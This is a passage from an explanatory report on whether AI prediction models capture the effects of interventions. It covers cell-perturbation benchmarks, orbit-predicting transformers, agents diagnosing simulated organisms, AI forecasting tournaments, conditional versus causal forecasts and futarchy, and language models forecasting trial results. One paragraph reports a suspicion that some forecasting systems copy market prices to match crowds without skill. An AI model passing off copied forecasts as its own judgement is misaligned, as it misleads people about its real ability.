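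The prediction that switching off X changes nothing has a correlation of 0.98 with the true result. Scoring only the changes from untreated cells removes that problem, but a prediction can still score well without containing any information about X. Suppose gene 3 rises whichever gene the experimenters alter, perhaps because any alteration stresses the cells. If the average of other experiments is used as the prediction, it includes this rise, so its predicted changes have a correlation of 0.79 with the true ones. *Systema* (Viñas Torné and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring changes from the average altered cell instead, which would give this prediction no credit.

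The same problem appears in real data. Li, You and colleagues (2026) tested 13 methods on 25 datasets in *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models*. When they scored expression levels for newly altered genes, correlations were above 0.95 in most datasets, and highest where the alteration had the smallest effect. When they scored changes in expression instead, larger effects were easier to predict. A high score on expression levels therefore mostly reflects how well a model predicts what the cells look like without the alteration. *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (2026) found that every model it tested could approximate the overall expression profile, but correlations for the changes were modest.

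Miller and colleagues argue in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* that the negative findings about these models stem largely from poor scoring measures. This is a fair objection to the claim that the models have no predictive value, but outperforming an uninformative baseline is a weak test.

In *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models*, Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues (2026) compared eight methods on six datasets and found that one common measure was very unstable. Scoring up to 4,000 genes instead of 50 changed the winner in 87% of comparisons. After allowing for this, the best method overall was a random forest, which averages many simple decision trees. It used the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of what biologists know about each gene. The runner-up was another random forest, which used descriptions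 of genes taken from a pretrained model. Pretraining therefore produces useful descriptions of genes, but as of late 2026 the larger models do not consistently predict the effects of interventions better than simpler methods. A recent review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, describes the question as still open.

### Planetary orbits

Astronomers could predict the paths of planets before they could explain them. In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler showed that planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and the planet:

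F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. For an undisturbed planet, the ellipse is enough to predict the path. But if a collision knocked the planet off course, the old ellipse would be useless, while Newton's law would give the new path from the planet's new position and velocity.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits well has learned Newton's law. The team trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

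A network that already represents forces should need only a few examples to start predicting them. The researchers therefore trained it further on the true forces at 1% of the points along the orbits of our own solar system, but it predicted the rest poorly. They repeated this with 10,000 solar systems and used a program that searches for a formula to match the network's predictions. The program found a different wrong formula for each of five samples of systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not involve distance. When the researchers gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

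That comparison is somewhat unfair to the network. A heavier planet feels a stronger pull but is harder to move by the same factor, so the network could hardly have learned a planet's mass, on which the force depends, from its path alone. Vafa and colleagues' design partly deals with this because the extra training included two true force values from every system in the test. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the masses can be inferred from the bodies' movements, and the formula was again wrong.

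*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and at the start of training the network had no information about which bins were next to each other. Liu and Sanborn's team used ordinary numbers instead, added noise during training, and varied how many past positions the network could use. They measured how accurately a simple linear formula could recover the force, or the shape of the ellipse, from the network's internal activity, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

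| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with the longer history made more accurate predictions, but it represented Kepler's ellipse better than Newton's force. Anyone choosing between the two networks on accuracy would have picked it.

This shows that a transformer can represent the force, at least in an easier setting where every sun has the same mass. The network may not use the force to make its predictions, however, since information can be present in a network without affecting its output. Neither team pushed a planet off course to check whether the predictions still held, so both studies test whether a model has learned a mechanism, not whether it can predict the effects of interventions.

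### Simulated organisms

The orbit networks learned only by watching. Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, tested language-model agents that could run their own experiments. Each simulated organism has 20 genes that raise or lower one another's activity, three outside signals and three measurable traits. One gene is stuck at high or low activity, or one signal is stuck on, which pushes at least one trait out of its healthy range. All the names are invented, so the agent gains nothing from biology it has read about. It has a budget of 31 experiments and works in four steps:

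1. It changes genes or switches on signals and sees how the traits respond.
2. It predicts the traits after two new combinations of gene changes.
3. It names the faulty part and how it is stuck, and cannot revise this later.
4. It tests treatments meant to bring the traits back to normal.

The prediction score is the share of traits predicted to within 0.10 of the true value. The diagnosis score is 1 for the right part and fault, and 0.5 for the right part with the wrong fault. The rescue score is the share of abnormal traits that return to the healthy range. The table shows averages over 20 organisms of medium difficulty.

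| Agent | Prediction | Diagnosis | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.92 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Simple program that blocks each gene once | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

Opus 4.6 rescued every organism but often misidentified the faulty part. This is possible because a treatment can act between the fault and the symptom. Suppose gene A is stuck at a high level, A raises gene B, and B raises a trait. An agent that finds that blocking B lowers the trait may diagnose B as the stuck gene. The diagnosis is wrong, but blocking B still brings the trait back to normal.

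The result suggests that choosing a good intervention doesn't always require a correct account of the cause. To choose this treatment, the agent needs only the probability of the healthy trait when B is blocked, P(healthy trait | do(block B)), and its experiments measured the effect of blocking B directly. With the heart rhythm drugs in CAST, by contrast, doctors had a believable mechanism but no good evidence of how the drugs affected survival. The rescues don't conflict with Richens and Everitt's theorem, because it concerns agents that choose well after many different changes.

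The organisms were fairly easy to rescue, however. The designers ensured that changing a single gene or signal could always correct at least one abnormal trait, and even the simple program in the last row scored 0.70. The score also ignores side effects, so a treatment that pushed a healthy trait out of range would not score any lower. If gene A also damaged something that nobody was measuring, blocking B would leave that damage in place, but someone who knew that A was at fault would have a reason to look for it.

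Gogleva and colleagues then investigated why the diagnoses failed. Across all difficulty levels, the permitted experiments were enough to identify the fault in 53 of 60 organisms. For organisms where an experiment could rule out a rival explanation, agents ran at least one such experiment in 91% of sessions, but reached the right diagnosis in only 30% of those sessions.

The researchers next gave the models records of real sessions and asked which of two faults was present. The models chose correctly 88–100% of the time when they were also given the results each fault would produce, but only 51–74% of the time when they had to work out those results themselves. Chance would give 50%. The models could compare evidence with a prediction, but they were poor at deriving the prediction from a supposed mechanism.

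Agents that pushed the faulty part both up and down diagnosed it correctly 71% of the time, compared with 4% for agents that pushed it in only one direction. This correlation does not show that advising agents to test everything both ways would work because, as the researchers point out, an agent that already suspects the right part may test it more thoroughly.

The exact scores are uncertain. With 20 organisms, the margin of error on Opus 4.6's diagnosis score is about ±0.24. The team corrected an error in the rescue scores after a reviewer spotted it. The companion paper, *LUCA* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026), says that later fixes to the simulator may change some results. Newer models may also do better than Opus 4.6.

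### Training on the results of interventions

Training on experiments improves predictions about cells, as we would expect if observational records are the problem. In Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues' comparison, a simple linear model that had first learned from gene-silencing experiments in a different cell line consistently beat all the other methods at predicting the effects of newly altered genes. It did best on genes that behaved similarly in the two lines. Pretraining on observational cell records was only slightly better than starting from random numbers.

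Developers have since built much larger models that learn from experiments. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released one called STATE in 2025. Its developers reported that it was over 50% better at telling apart the effects of different alterations on several large datasets, according to the trade publication GEN. Panagopoulos and colleagues tested another, the Large Perturbation Model, and found that the random forest outperformed it. But in that comparison the model learned only from the six datasets being tested, so the result is weak evidence about the value of a much larger collection of experiments.

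The benefit may also be limited to the conditions covered by the experiments. Li and colleagues found that no method consistently predicted how a known treatment would affect a new type of cell. Xu's simulated economies had a similar limit, since the networks that did well had trained on policies covering the range in the test. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) sets a harder test of this kind, in which competitors must predict the effects of silencing genes in six cell lines, given only data on the unaltered cells and a list of the genes.

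Even interventional data that cover the right cases are not always enough. The agents in the organism study could choose their own experiments and usually saw the evidence they needed, but most of their diagnoses were still wrong. Better training data would not necessarily fix a failure to reason from evidence.

In simulations, researchers can measure such failures exactly, because they can run the same world with and without an action. But the designers also determine how large the failures are, for example by choosing how densely the genes are connected or whether a simple cure exists. The scores therefore can't be used to estimate how often an AI system's advice about schools or medicine would be wrong. The problem could be worse there, because people and institutions react to interventions in ways that planets do not. On the other hand, Gogleva and colleagues deliberately made prior reading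 useless, whereas a language model asked about a tutoring programme may have read the results of many tutoring trials.

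## How AI forecasters handle "if this happens" and "if we do this"

Unlike the agents in the organism study, which could run experiments but had read nothing useful about the organisms, AI systems that forecast world events have read a great deal but cannot experiment. The forecasters' strong record comes almost entirely from questions about what will happen, not what would happen if someone acted.

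### How good AI forecasting is now

The main comparison between AI and human forecasters is ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The Institute's president, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, gave the name "superforecasters" to a small group who were unusually good at predicting world events. Half of a system's ForecastBench score comes from questions about data series, such as share prices, and half from questions on prediction platforms, where people forecast or bet on one-off events.

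In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) found that superforecasters were still ahead of the leading language models. The following July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several language models. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on the prediction platform questions.

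The scores come from the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. ForecastBench converts this to an index:

index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) reports forecasting scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models with no special tuning. On this scale, answering 50% to every question scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100.

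Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. In *Not So Fast*, it points out that the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, mostly working alone, although research shows that they do better in teams. The AI systems are now answering different questions. The Institute adjusts for question difficulty, but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

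Good Judgment also suspects that some systems copy human forecasts. According to its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, when researchers showed GPT-4.5 the market prices for 122 questions, its forecasts matched the price exactly on 26 of them and had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices overall. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that a system able to look up the crowd's forecast can match the crowd without any forecasting skill. This matters for advice because a system usually has no market price to copy when asked what would happen if a particular school or company changed its plans.

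Tournaments on the forecasting platform Metaculus avoid most of these problems. Ten professional forecasters and a large number of bots answer the same new questions. The professionals can discuss each question and see one another's forecasts, but Metaculus hides those forecasts from the bots. For a yes-or-no question, the score that compares the ten best bots with the professionals is

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for it)

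A negative score means the professionals did better. The table combines results from *FutureEval Spring Results* and Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

| Tournament | Bots' average score | Bots' typical forecast where professionals gave 60% to the actual outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 49% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8% |

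Neither of the 2026 gaps is statistically significant. Individual professionals still have an edge, since four of the ten beat every bot in the summer.

The Metaculus Cup, which is open to everyone, had similar results. The blogger Alexander reports in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that humans took the first two places in spring 2026 and a bot from the company Preseen came third. De Neufville (2026), who works with Preseen, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on 20 August a bot was leading the summer Cup and bots held five of the top ten places. A Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck affects the exact order. Together, the results support the claim of rough parity on questions that resolve within months, even if Good Judgment is right about the weaknesses of ForecastBench.

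### Three questions about an election

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) uses an American election to explain why this skill may not carry over to advice. Suppose someone asks in 2025 whether the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats, then in opposition, win in 2026. They might win because the economy is already bad, and it might stay bad into 2027. The correct answer could then be yes even if their victory helped the economy.

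Some invented figures show how far apart the answers can be. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be good or bad in an election year. The opposition wins 80% of elections held in a bad economy and 40% of those held in a good one. The chance of a bad economy a year later depends on both the state of the economy and the winner:

| Economy in the election year | If the opposition wins | If the government wins |
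|---|---|---|
| Bad | 55% | 60% |
| Good | 15% | 20% |

In either economy, an opposition win lowers the chance of a bad economy next year by 5 percentage points. But two thirds of opposition wins happen when the economy is bad, compared with a quarter of government wins. With Y for a bad economy next year and X for an opposition win, the answers are:

| Question | Probability | Answer |
|---|---|---|
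| Will the economy be bad next year? | P(Y) | 37% |
| Will it be bad if the opposition turns out to win? | P(Y given X) | 42% |
| Will it be bad if the government turns out to win? | P(Y given not X) | 30% |
| Would it be bad if something made the opposition win? | P(Y given do(X)) | 35% |
| Would it be bad if something made the government win? | P(Y given do(not X)) | 40% |

The second and third answers are conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome if some event turns out to occur, for whatever reason. The last two are causal forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome if something brings the event about without changing anything that the event itself doesn't affect. Here the opposition looks 12 points worse for the economy in the conditional forecasts but is 5 points better in the causal ones. A voter who relied on perfectly accurate conditional forecasts would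 choose the wrong party.

Conditional forecasts are still the right ones for someone who can't influence the event, such as a company deciding how much cash to hold in case the opposition wins.

### Only one branch gets a score

Researchers can use real elections to score only conditional forecasts. If the opposition wins, they can check the forecast for that case, but the forecast for a government win is void because nobody can observe what would have followed. Over many elections like the invented one, a bad economy would follow 42% of opposition wins and 30% of government wins. A forecaster who gave the causal answers of 35% and 40% would get a Brier score about 0.007 worse than one who gave the conditional answers. That is roughly ten times the gap that Harford's figures imply between superforecasters and the best AI systems. Training an AI system to score well on resolved conditional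 questions would therefore push it away from the causal answers.

Traders in conditional prediction markets have the same incentive. A contract might pay $1 if the opposition wins and the economy is bad next year, and refund buyers in full if the opposition doesn't win. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed futarchy, a system of government that would adopt whichever policies such markets predict will do most for an agreed measure of welfare.

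In 2025 the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argued in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that futarchy, which uses conditional markets to make decisions, can't work as proposed, because the markets estimate P(Y | X) and a decision needs P(Y | do(X)). In one example, Tesla's board consults two markets on the company's share price. Trades in the first count only if the board fires Elon Musk, and trades in the second count only if he stays. A lower price in the first market might mean that firing him would hurt Tesla, or that a falling share price would get him fired. Asking about a firing next week and the share price in six months largely removes the second possibility. But suppose traders have heard a rumour that the chair wants to ruin Musk and might damage Tesla to do so. A firing would make the rumour more believable, so the price in the first market could be lower even if traders thought a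 new chief executive would do a better job.

The objection dates back to at least 2013, when Hanson wrote that market prices "can be seriously distorted" if the people making a decision know things that traders do not. Anders_H's 2015 post *Prediction Markets are Confounded* described how a society governed by such markets could choose the wrong president.

One possible answer is to let the market make the decision, so that the board's private motives no longer matter. Dynomight replies with an example of two coins, each with its own market. After a week, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price. Its contracts pay $1 if it lands heads, and buyers in the other market get their money back. A trader is sure that coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and the trader thinks there is a 59% chance that this is heads.

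Coin A is the better choice, but the trader should be willing to pay more for coin B, because other traders might find out whether coin B always lands heads or always lands tails. If it always lands heads, they will push up its price, the organiser will flip it, and the trader will win. If it always lands tails, its price will fall and the trader will get a refund. The refund protects the trader from losing money on a bad coin, so the price no longer reflects how good the coin is on average.

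A commenter objected that this reasoning fails when it matters most. If nobody has learned anything about coin B and its price is about to overtake coin A's, the next buyer would be paying more than 60 cents for a 59% chance of a dollar. Traders should sell instead, so the better coin should still end up with the higher price. Dynomight answered that the final price will almost always reflect some extra information about the coin, and that nobody had stated assumptions under which market prices would give the causal answer.

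The commenter gives a good reason to doubt that the market would often pick the worse option. But the commenter also concedes that prices for options unlikely to win can be wrong, so the difference between two prices doesn't reliably measure how much better one option is. Someone weighing a policy's benefit against its cost needs to know how much better it is.

Hanson replied in the same discussion that traders and decision-makers should use the same kind of conditional probability, but he took no position on which kind. This does not help the voter in the election example, because the most profitable estimates there are 42% and 30%, which favour the wrong party.

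Dynomight also proved that changing the payouts cannot solve the problem as long as a low price cancels all bets. Suppose two traders agree about what will happen in every case where the market approves a policy, but disagree about what the policy would do in the cases where the market rejects it. They therefore disagree about the policy's average effect. But because rejection means a refund, they expect the same profit from any bid under any payout rule, so they will bid the same amount and their bids won't reveal the disagreement.

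*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* makes the related argument that the good record of ordinary prediction markets does not carry over to markets used to make decisions, because that record comes from markets that do not influence what they predict.

### Choosing at random, and what it costs

Random choice can fix these incentives for the same reason it works in a medical trial. The computer scientist Yiling Chen and colleagues showed that traders have a reason to report their true beliefs about every option if the decision-maker gives each option some chance of being chosen, whatever the prices, and divides traders' gains and losses by the chance that the selected option had of being chosen.

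Suppose a city will adopt the policy that the market favours with a probability of 95%, and the other policy with a probability of 5%. It multiplies gains and losses by 1/0.95, or about 1.05, if it adopts the favoured policy and by 1/0.05, or 20, if it adopts the other. Averaged over the two possibilities, a forecast about either policy counts equally:

0.95 × 1.05 ≈ 0.05 × 20 = 1

Traders then gain nothing by trying to influence which policy wins. They also can't count on a refund for bets on a bad option, because the city might adopt it anyway. The city's choice depends only on the prices and a random draw, so it reveals nothing about what officials privately know.

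One time in twenty, this design makes the city adopt the policy it thinks is worse. If that policy would create 1,000 fewer jobs, the average loss is 50 jobs per decision. Lowering the probability to 0.1% would reduce the average loss to one job, but the city would then have to multiply some payouts by 1,000, and traders would need enough money to cover equally large losses. The method is unsuitable for some decisions, such as whether to go to war, which no responsible government would leave to a random draw.

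### ForecastBench-Sim

In a computer game, researchers can play out both options from the same starting point. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tests forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations found cities, develop technology and fight one another. Computer players control all the civilisations. The researchers stop each game at turn 60 and write a report of about 300 lines on its state and history, with maps. Forecasters read the report and answer questions about later turns, such as whether a civilisation will have more than 25 cities at turn 240.

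In the main test, 30 language models answered 4,655 yes-or-no questions about 11 games. The questions ask for P(Y) with no condition. Among the nine models the researchers examined more closely, average Brier scores ranged from 0.220 for GPT-5.1 to 0.313 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while answering 50% every time would score 0.25. The models made almost no mistakes on questions about turn 60 itself, so they could read the reports, but they had trouble predicting the games. Across all 30 models, those that did better in the games also tended to do better on ForecastBench's data questions, with a rank correlation of 0.43. Newer models may do better.

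For the causal part, the researchers copy the saved game at turn 60, change one thing, and let the altered game run. They tried two changes: switching a civilisation's government to a republic, and adding 500 gold to its treasury. Each model made one forecast without being told of the change and another after being told. The researchers compared both forecasts with what happened in the altered game:

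intervention gain = error of the first forecast − error of the second

A positive gain means the model's forecast improved after it was told about the change. For example, if a model raises its forecast from 40% to 50% for an event that then happens, the squared error falls from 0.36 to 0.25, a gain of 0.11. The average gain was positive for all nine models, ranging from 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

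So the models usually adjusted in the right direction, but this is an easy test to pass. A model that made only a tenth of the correct adjustment would still show a gain. Some questions ask whether a treasury will exceed a certain amount. A model could improve its answers to these just by adding 500 gold, which is more than the 455 gold the richest civilisation had at turn 60 in the game report the paper prints.

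The gains also don't show whether the models can tell a conditional question from a causal one. In Freeciv, a civilisation normally has to discover a technology called The Republic before it can become a republic. Civilisations that become republics by themselves may therefore be more advanced than the rest, and would probably do better even if the change of government had no effect. A good test would be to ask the models about republics that arose naturally and republics that the researchers created, and check whether the answers differ as they should. Lee and colleagues describe how to collect the natural cases from a large set of games, but they have not yet released that part.

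They also tested whether the wording of a conditional question alone affects forecasts, using one other model, Claude Opus 4.5. They gave it the real condition about the republic and, separately, a placebo condition that changed nothing.

| What the question told Opus 4.5 | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.169 |
| Placebo condition | 0.165 |
| The government becomes a republic | 0.360 |

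Lee and colleagues conclude that the model was responding to the content of the condition and not just to the word "if". That seems right, but the last score is much worse than the 0.25 a model would get by answering 50% every time. If the researchers scored it against the altered game, as they did for the other nine models, then learning about the intervention made Opus 4.5's forecasts far less accurate, because the model took the intervention into account but was badly wrong about its effects.

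Lee and colleagues call the causal part a demonstration rather than a full benchmark. It covers only two interventions, and they ran each altered game once, so chance events affect the scores. They suggest replaying each game many times to measure the true probabilities. The computer players also follow fixed rules, whereas people change their behaviour when policy changes, as Lucas argued.

Alexander thinks the game can still be informative. Real events are harder to forecast than Freeciv, but he sees no obvious reason why the drop in accuracy from ordinary to conditional to causal questions should differ between the two. It might differ because a language model's training data contains far more about elections and taxes than about Freeciv. That could help the model answer real causal questions, or lead it to repeat correlations found in the data.

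There is very little evidence on how AI systems handle real conditional questions. Alexander, who spoke to people at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the Institute tested AI systems on such questions around late 2025. The systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions and seemed not to fully understand conditional ones, though he gives no figures. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters at these questions. A new test should produce results in 2027.

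### Causal forecasts as a product

Some companies already sell conditional forecasts, and Alexander lists FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic among them. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* says its system forecasts an outcome twice, once with the condition true and once with it false, and makes the two forecasts together so they are consistent. In one example, a customer asks about the future revenue of several AI companies if the United States tightens its export controls on computing hardware. Rapid AI progress could both lead the government to tighten controls and raise the companies' revenue. An investor might want a forecast that includes this connection, but an official deciding whether to tighten the controls would not.

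FutureSearch tells customers to use a separate tool for choices they control, such as how much to fund a project. The tool forecasts the outcome of each option as a causal question, with stated assumptions about the intervention. Alexander raised the problem in a draft he sent to the company in July 2026, and he reports that it then added causal forecasts. Offering two tools at least makes customers consider which question they are asking. The company is less careful in its guide, which says that two nearly identical forecasts show that the condition has no bearing on the outcome. In the election example, if an opposition win lowered the chance of a bad economy by about 17 points instead of 5, the two conditional forecasts would be nearly the same despite that effect.

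A simpler method is to ask an ordinary AI forecaster to treat a conditional question as a causal one. The experts Alexander consulted were not enthusiastic about this, but they suggested building a causal forecast out of many conditional ones. In the election example, an AI system would forecast next year's economy for all four combinations of this year's economy and the winner. It would then average over the two economies, giving each the same weight whoever wins:

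- opposition wins: 0.5 × 55% + 0.5 × 15% = 35%
- government wins: 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%

These are the correct causal forecasts. The method is back-door adjustment with an AI system's judgements in place of recorded frequencies, and it needs the same assumptions. The combinations must include every common cause of the vote and the economy, such as a war, and leave out anything the election result changes, such as business confidence after the election.

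Alexander points out that humans could never forecast all 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no variables, but an AI system could, for what he calls a bit more money. The one FutureSearch forecast he tried in July cost $8. At that price, all 1,024 would cost about $8,000, although a system that reused its research could do it for less.

Accuracy is a bigger difficulty than cost. An error that is the same for both winners cancels out when one forecast is subtracted from the other, but an error that affects only one winner remains, and it would not have to be large to obscure an effect of 5 points. Many of the combinations will also be too rare for past forecasts to show how accurate the system is on them. At least one company is trying something like this method, according to Alexander, but nobody has published a study of how well it works.

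## Language models forecasting the results of randomised experiments

Researchers can observe only what followed the actual result of an election, but a randomised trial shows them outcomes both with and without a treatment, because one group gets it and a similar group does not. They can therefore score forecasts of the treatment effect itself, and a forecaster who substitutes a correlation will tend to score badly. Language models now do well on this test, which is the strongest evidence that predictive models can contain some information about the effects of interventions.

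### Forecasts from study plans

Economists often register a plan before they run a trial that describes the treatment, the participants and the outcomes they will measure. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave such plans to six language models and asked them to forecast results that came out in 2026. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers, 34 of which report randomised experiments. The treatments include AI tutoring, rewards for using less electricity at peak times and online "buddies" for job seekers.

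Claude Opus 5 wrote the questions from the plans and GPT-6 Astra checked them, both without access to the results. One question asked by how many percentage points eight pricing schemes, taken together, would change the chance that a shop visitor bought something. The forecasting models could not search the web. Each gave an average forecast and a range, which Vivalt converted into standard deviations of the outcome. Each model forecast results only from papers released after its knowledge cutoff, so Astra, the newest, had 862 questions from the 21 papers released since May 2026.

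Astra's median error was 0.053 SD, or about 1.3 points on a school test with an SD of 25 points. But most of the effects were small too, so even guessing the average effect in the other papers would have given a median error of only 0.082 SD. The table shows the mean squared errors of all six models on the papers released since May. This measure penalises large misses more heavily.

| Forecaster | Knowledge cutoff | Mean squared error | After removing chance error in the trials |
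|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | 0.0299 | 0.0245 |
| Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 0.0226 | 0.0149 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | 0.0233 | 0.0162 |
| Opus 4.8 | January 2026 | 0.0226 | 0.0148 |
| Fable 5 | January 2026 | 0.0235 | 0.0160 |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | 0.0213 | 0.0145 |
| Average of the other papers | | 0.0348 | 0.0323 |
| Always zero | | 0.0400 | 0.0383 |

The last column allows for luck. A trial's estimate differs from the true effect by chance, so even a perfect forecast of the true effect would miss the reported one. Vivalt corrected for this by subtracting the square of each estimate's standard error:

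adjusted error = (forecast − reported effect)² − (standard error)²

This was possible for 538 of the questions, from 19 papers. On those, Astra's squared error was less than half that of either simple rule.

The models' estimates of their own uncertainty were also fairly accurate. Each model gave a range that should contain the reported effect 80% of the time. The ranges from five of the models contained it between 75% and 83% of the time, and those from GPT-5.1 contained it 65% of the time. Wider ranges generally went with larger errors, so a reader could tell in advance which forecasts to trust less. Astra's forecasts were slightly too spread out. When one forecast was 0.10 SD higher than another, the reported effect was on average only about 0.086 SD higher.

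Averaging unrelated papers is a weak baseline, since anyone planning a cash transfer would look up earlier trials of cash transfers. Vivalt therefore took an older collection of development studies, covering 47 combinations of a programme and an outcome, and predicted each study's result from the other studies of the same combination. With effects rescaled to match the size of those in the newest papers, these predictions had a squared error of 0.0352, compared with 0.0213 for Astra's. But the two figures come from different studies, and with so few papers the gap could be due to chance (p = 0.12). The models probably do better than averaging past trials. Vivalt did not ask human experts to forecast the same results.

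### Could the models have seen the results?

A model trained on text that included a paper's findings would seem to forecast them well. To prevent this, Vivalt searched seminar abstracts, slides, reports and news stories for early signs of each result, and excluded any paper whose result might have been disclosed. Vivalt also asked the models whether they recalled each result. Their answers indicated recall of some results from excluded papers but none from papers in the sample, so the question could detect leaks.

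Leaks in the last weeks before a paper's release can't explain much of the models' success. Opus 4.6 learned from data ending in August 2025, at least eight months before the papers in the table came out, and it did almost as well as Astra. Even after Vivalt removed up to half of the papers, starting with those each model had forecast best, the models still beat the average of the remaining papers.

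Some of the plans contained strong hints about the results. One experiment tested whether nursing homes respond differently to applicants of different races, and its plan cited a pilot that had found gaps of 15, 11 and 20 percentage points. Three papers with pilot findings supplied 611 of Astra's 862 questions. But the mean squared error weights every paper equally, however many questions it has. Without those three papers, Astra's error was 0.023, compared with 0.038 for the average of the others.

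Much of the total error comes from a few papers where the forecasts were very far off. Astra's error stays between 0.018 and 0.022 when any one paper is left out, so no single paper is responsible for the result. Still, 21 papers is a small sample, and the differences between the newer models are too small to rank them.

### Simulated respondents

A language model can also forecast an experiment by playing the participants. In a study published in *Nature* in 2026, the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues did this mainly for survey experiments in psychology and political science. The economist Steve Bickley describes the predictions as surprisingly good. A 2024 version of the study used GPT-4 to predict 70 experiments on representative samples of Americans. According to *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2023), the predicted and actual effects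 correlated at 0.85, but the predictions were systematically too large, and their errors were large compared with those of human forecasters.

Predictions can correlate highly with true effects and still have large errors, because correlation does not depend on scale. Suppose three treatments have true effects of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 SD, and a model predicts 0.15, 0.30 and 0.45. The correlation is perfect, so the model would correctly choose the best treatment. But its mean squared error is about 0.047, four times that of guessing zero each time, and anyone using its predictions to compare a treatment's benefit with its cost would overestimate the benefit threefold.

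Other results are mixed. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues found in *Can large language models help predict results* that GPT-4 matched a group of 119 human experts in forecasting one large experiment on emotions and gender. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* concludes that simulated answers sometimes approximate human ones but cannot reliably replace them.

Simulations that predict people's answers well can also predict treatment effects poorly. One project simulated more than 2,000 people using their answers to over 500 questions. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports that the simulations gave the right answer to 72% of the questions held back for testing, which was 88% of the rate at which real people repeated their own earlier answers. But Gui and Toubia note that in 11 behavioural economics experiments, simulations that were accurate about individuals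 reproduced only about half of the treatment effects.

### When changing the price changes everything else

Gui and Toubia identified one reason why simulated experiments go wrong. They told a small model, GPT-4o mini, that it was a customer in a grocery store, gave it a product's price and asked whether it would buy the product. They repeated this for 40 products at 11 prices, from zero to twice the usual price, and asked nearly 1,000 Americans the same questions. As expected, people bought less as the price rose, but the simulated customers bought most at middling prices and less when the product was cheap.

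To find out why, the researchers had the model fill in details that the prompt left out. When the stated price was higher, the model gave higher prices for the customer's last purchase and for competing products, and a longer time until the product expired. These links are plausible in real shopping records, where a high price often indicates an expensive shop. They are a mistake in an experiment, because changing a price tag does not change what the customer paid last month. The researchers wanted P(buys | do(price)), but their prompt specified P(buys | price).

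When a shop runs a trial with real customers, random assignment prevents systematic differences between the groups, even in details the researchers don't specify, because the customers and the shop already exist. A simulated customer exists only in the prompt, so the model has to fill in the missing details, and what it fills in can depend on the treatment.

One remedy is to specify more details in the prompt, which is another way of adjusting for confounders. Adding facts such as age and income improved the predictions at first, but beyond a certain point more facts made them worse. Mentioning a detail draws attention to it. Once the prompt gave the price of a competing drink, simulated customers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than its rival and never otherwise, although real shoppers often don't check the rival's price.

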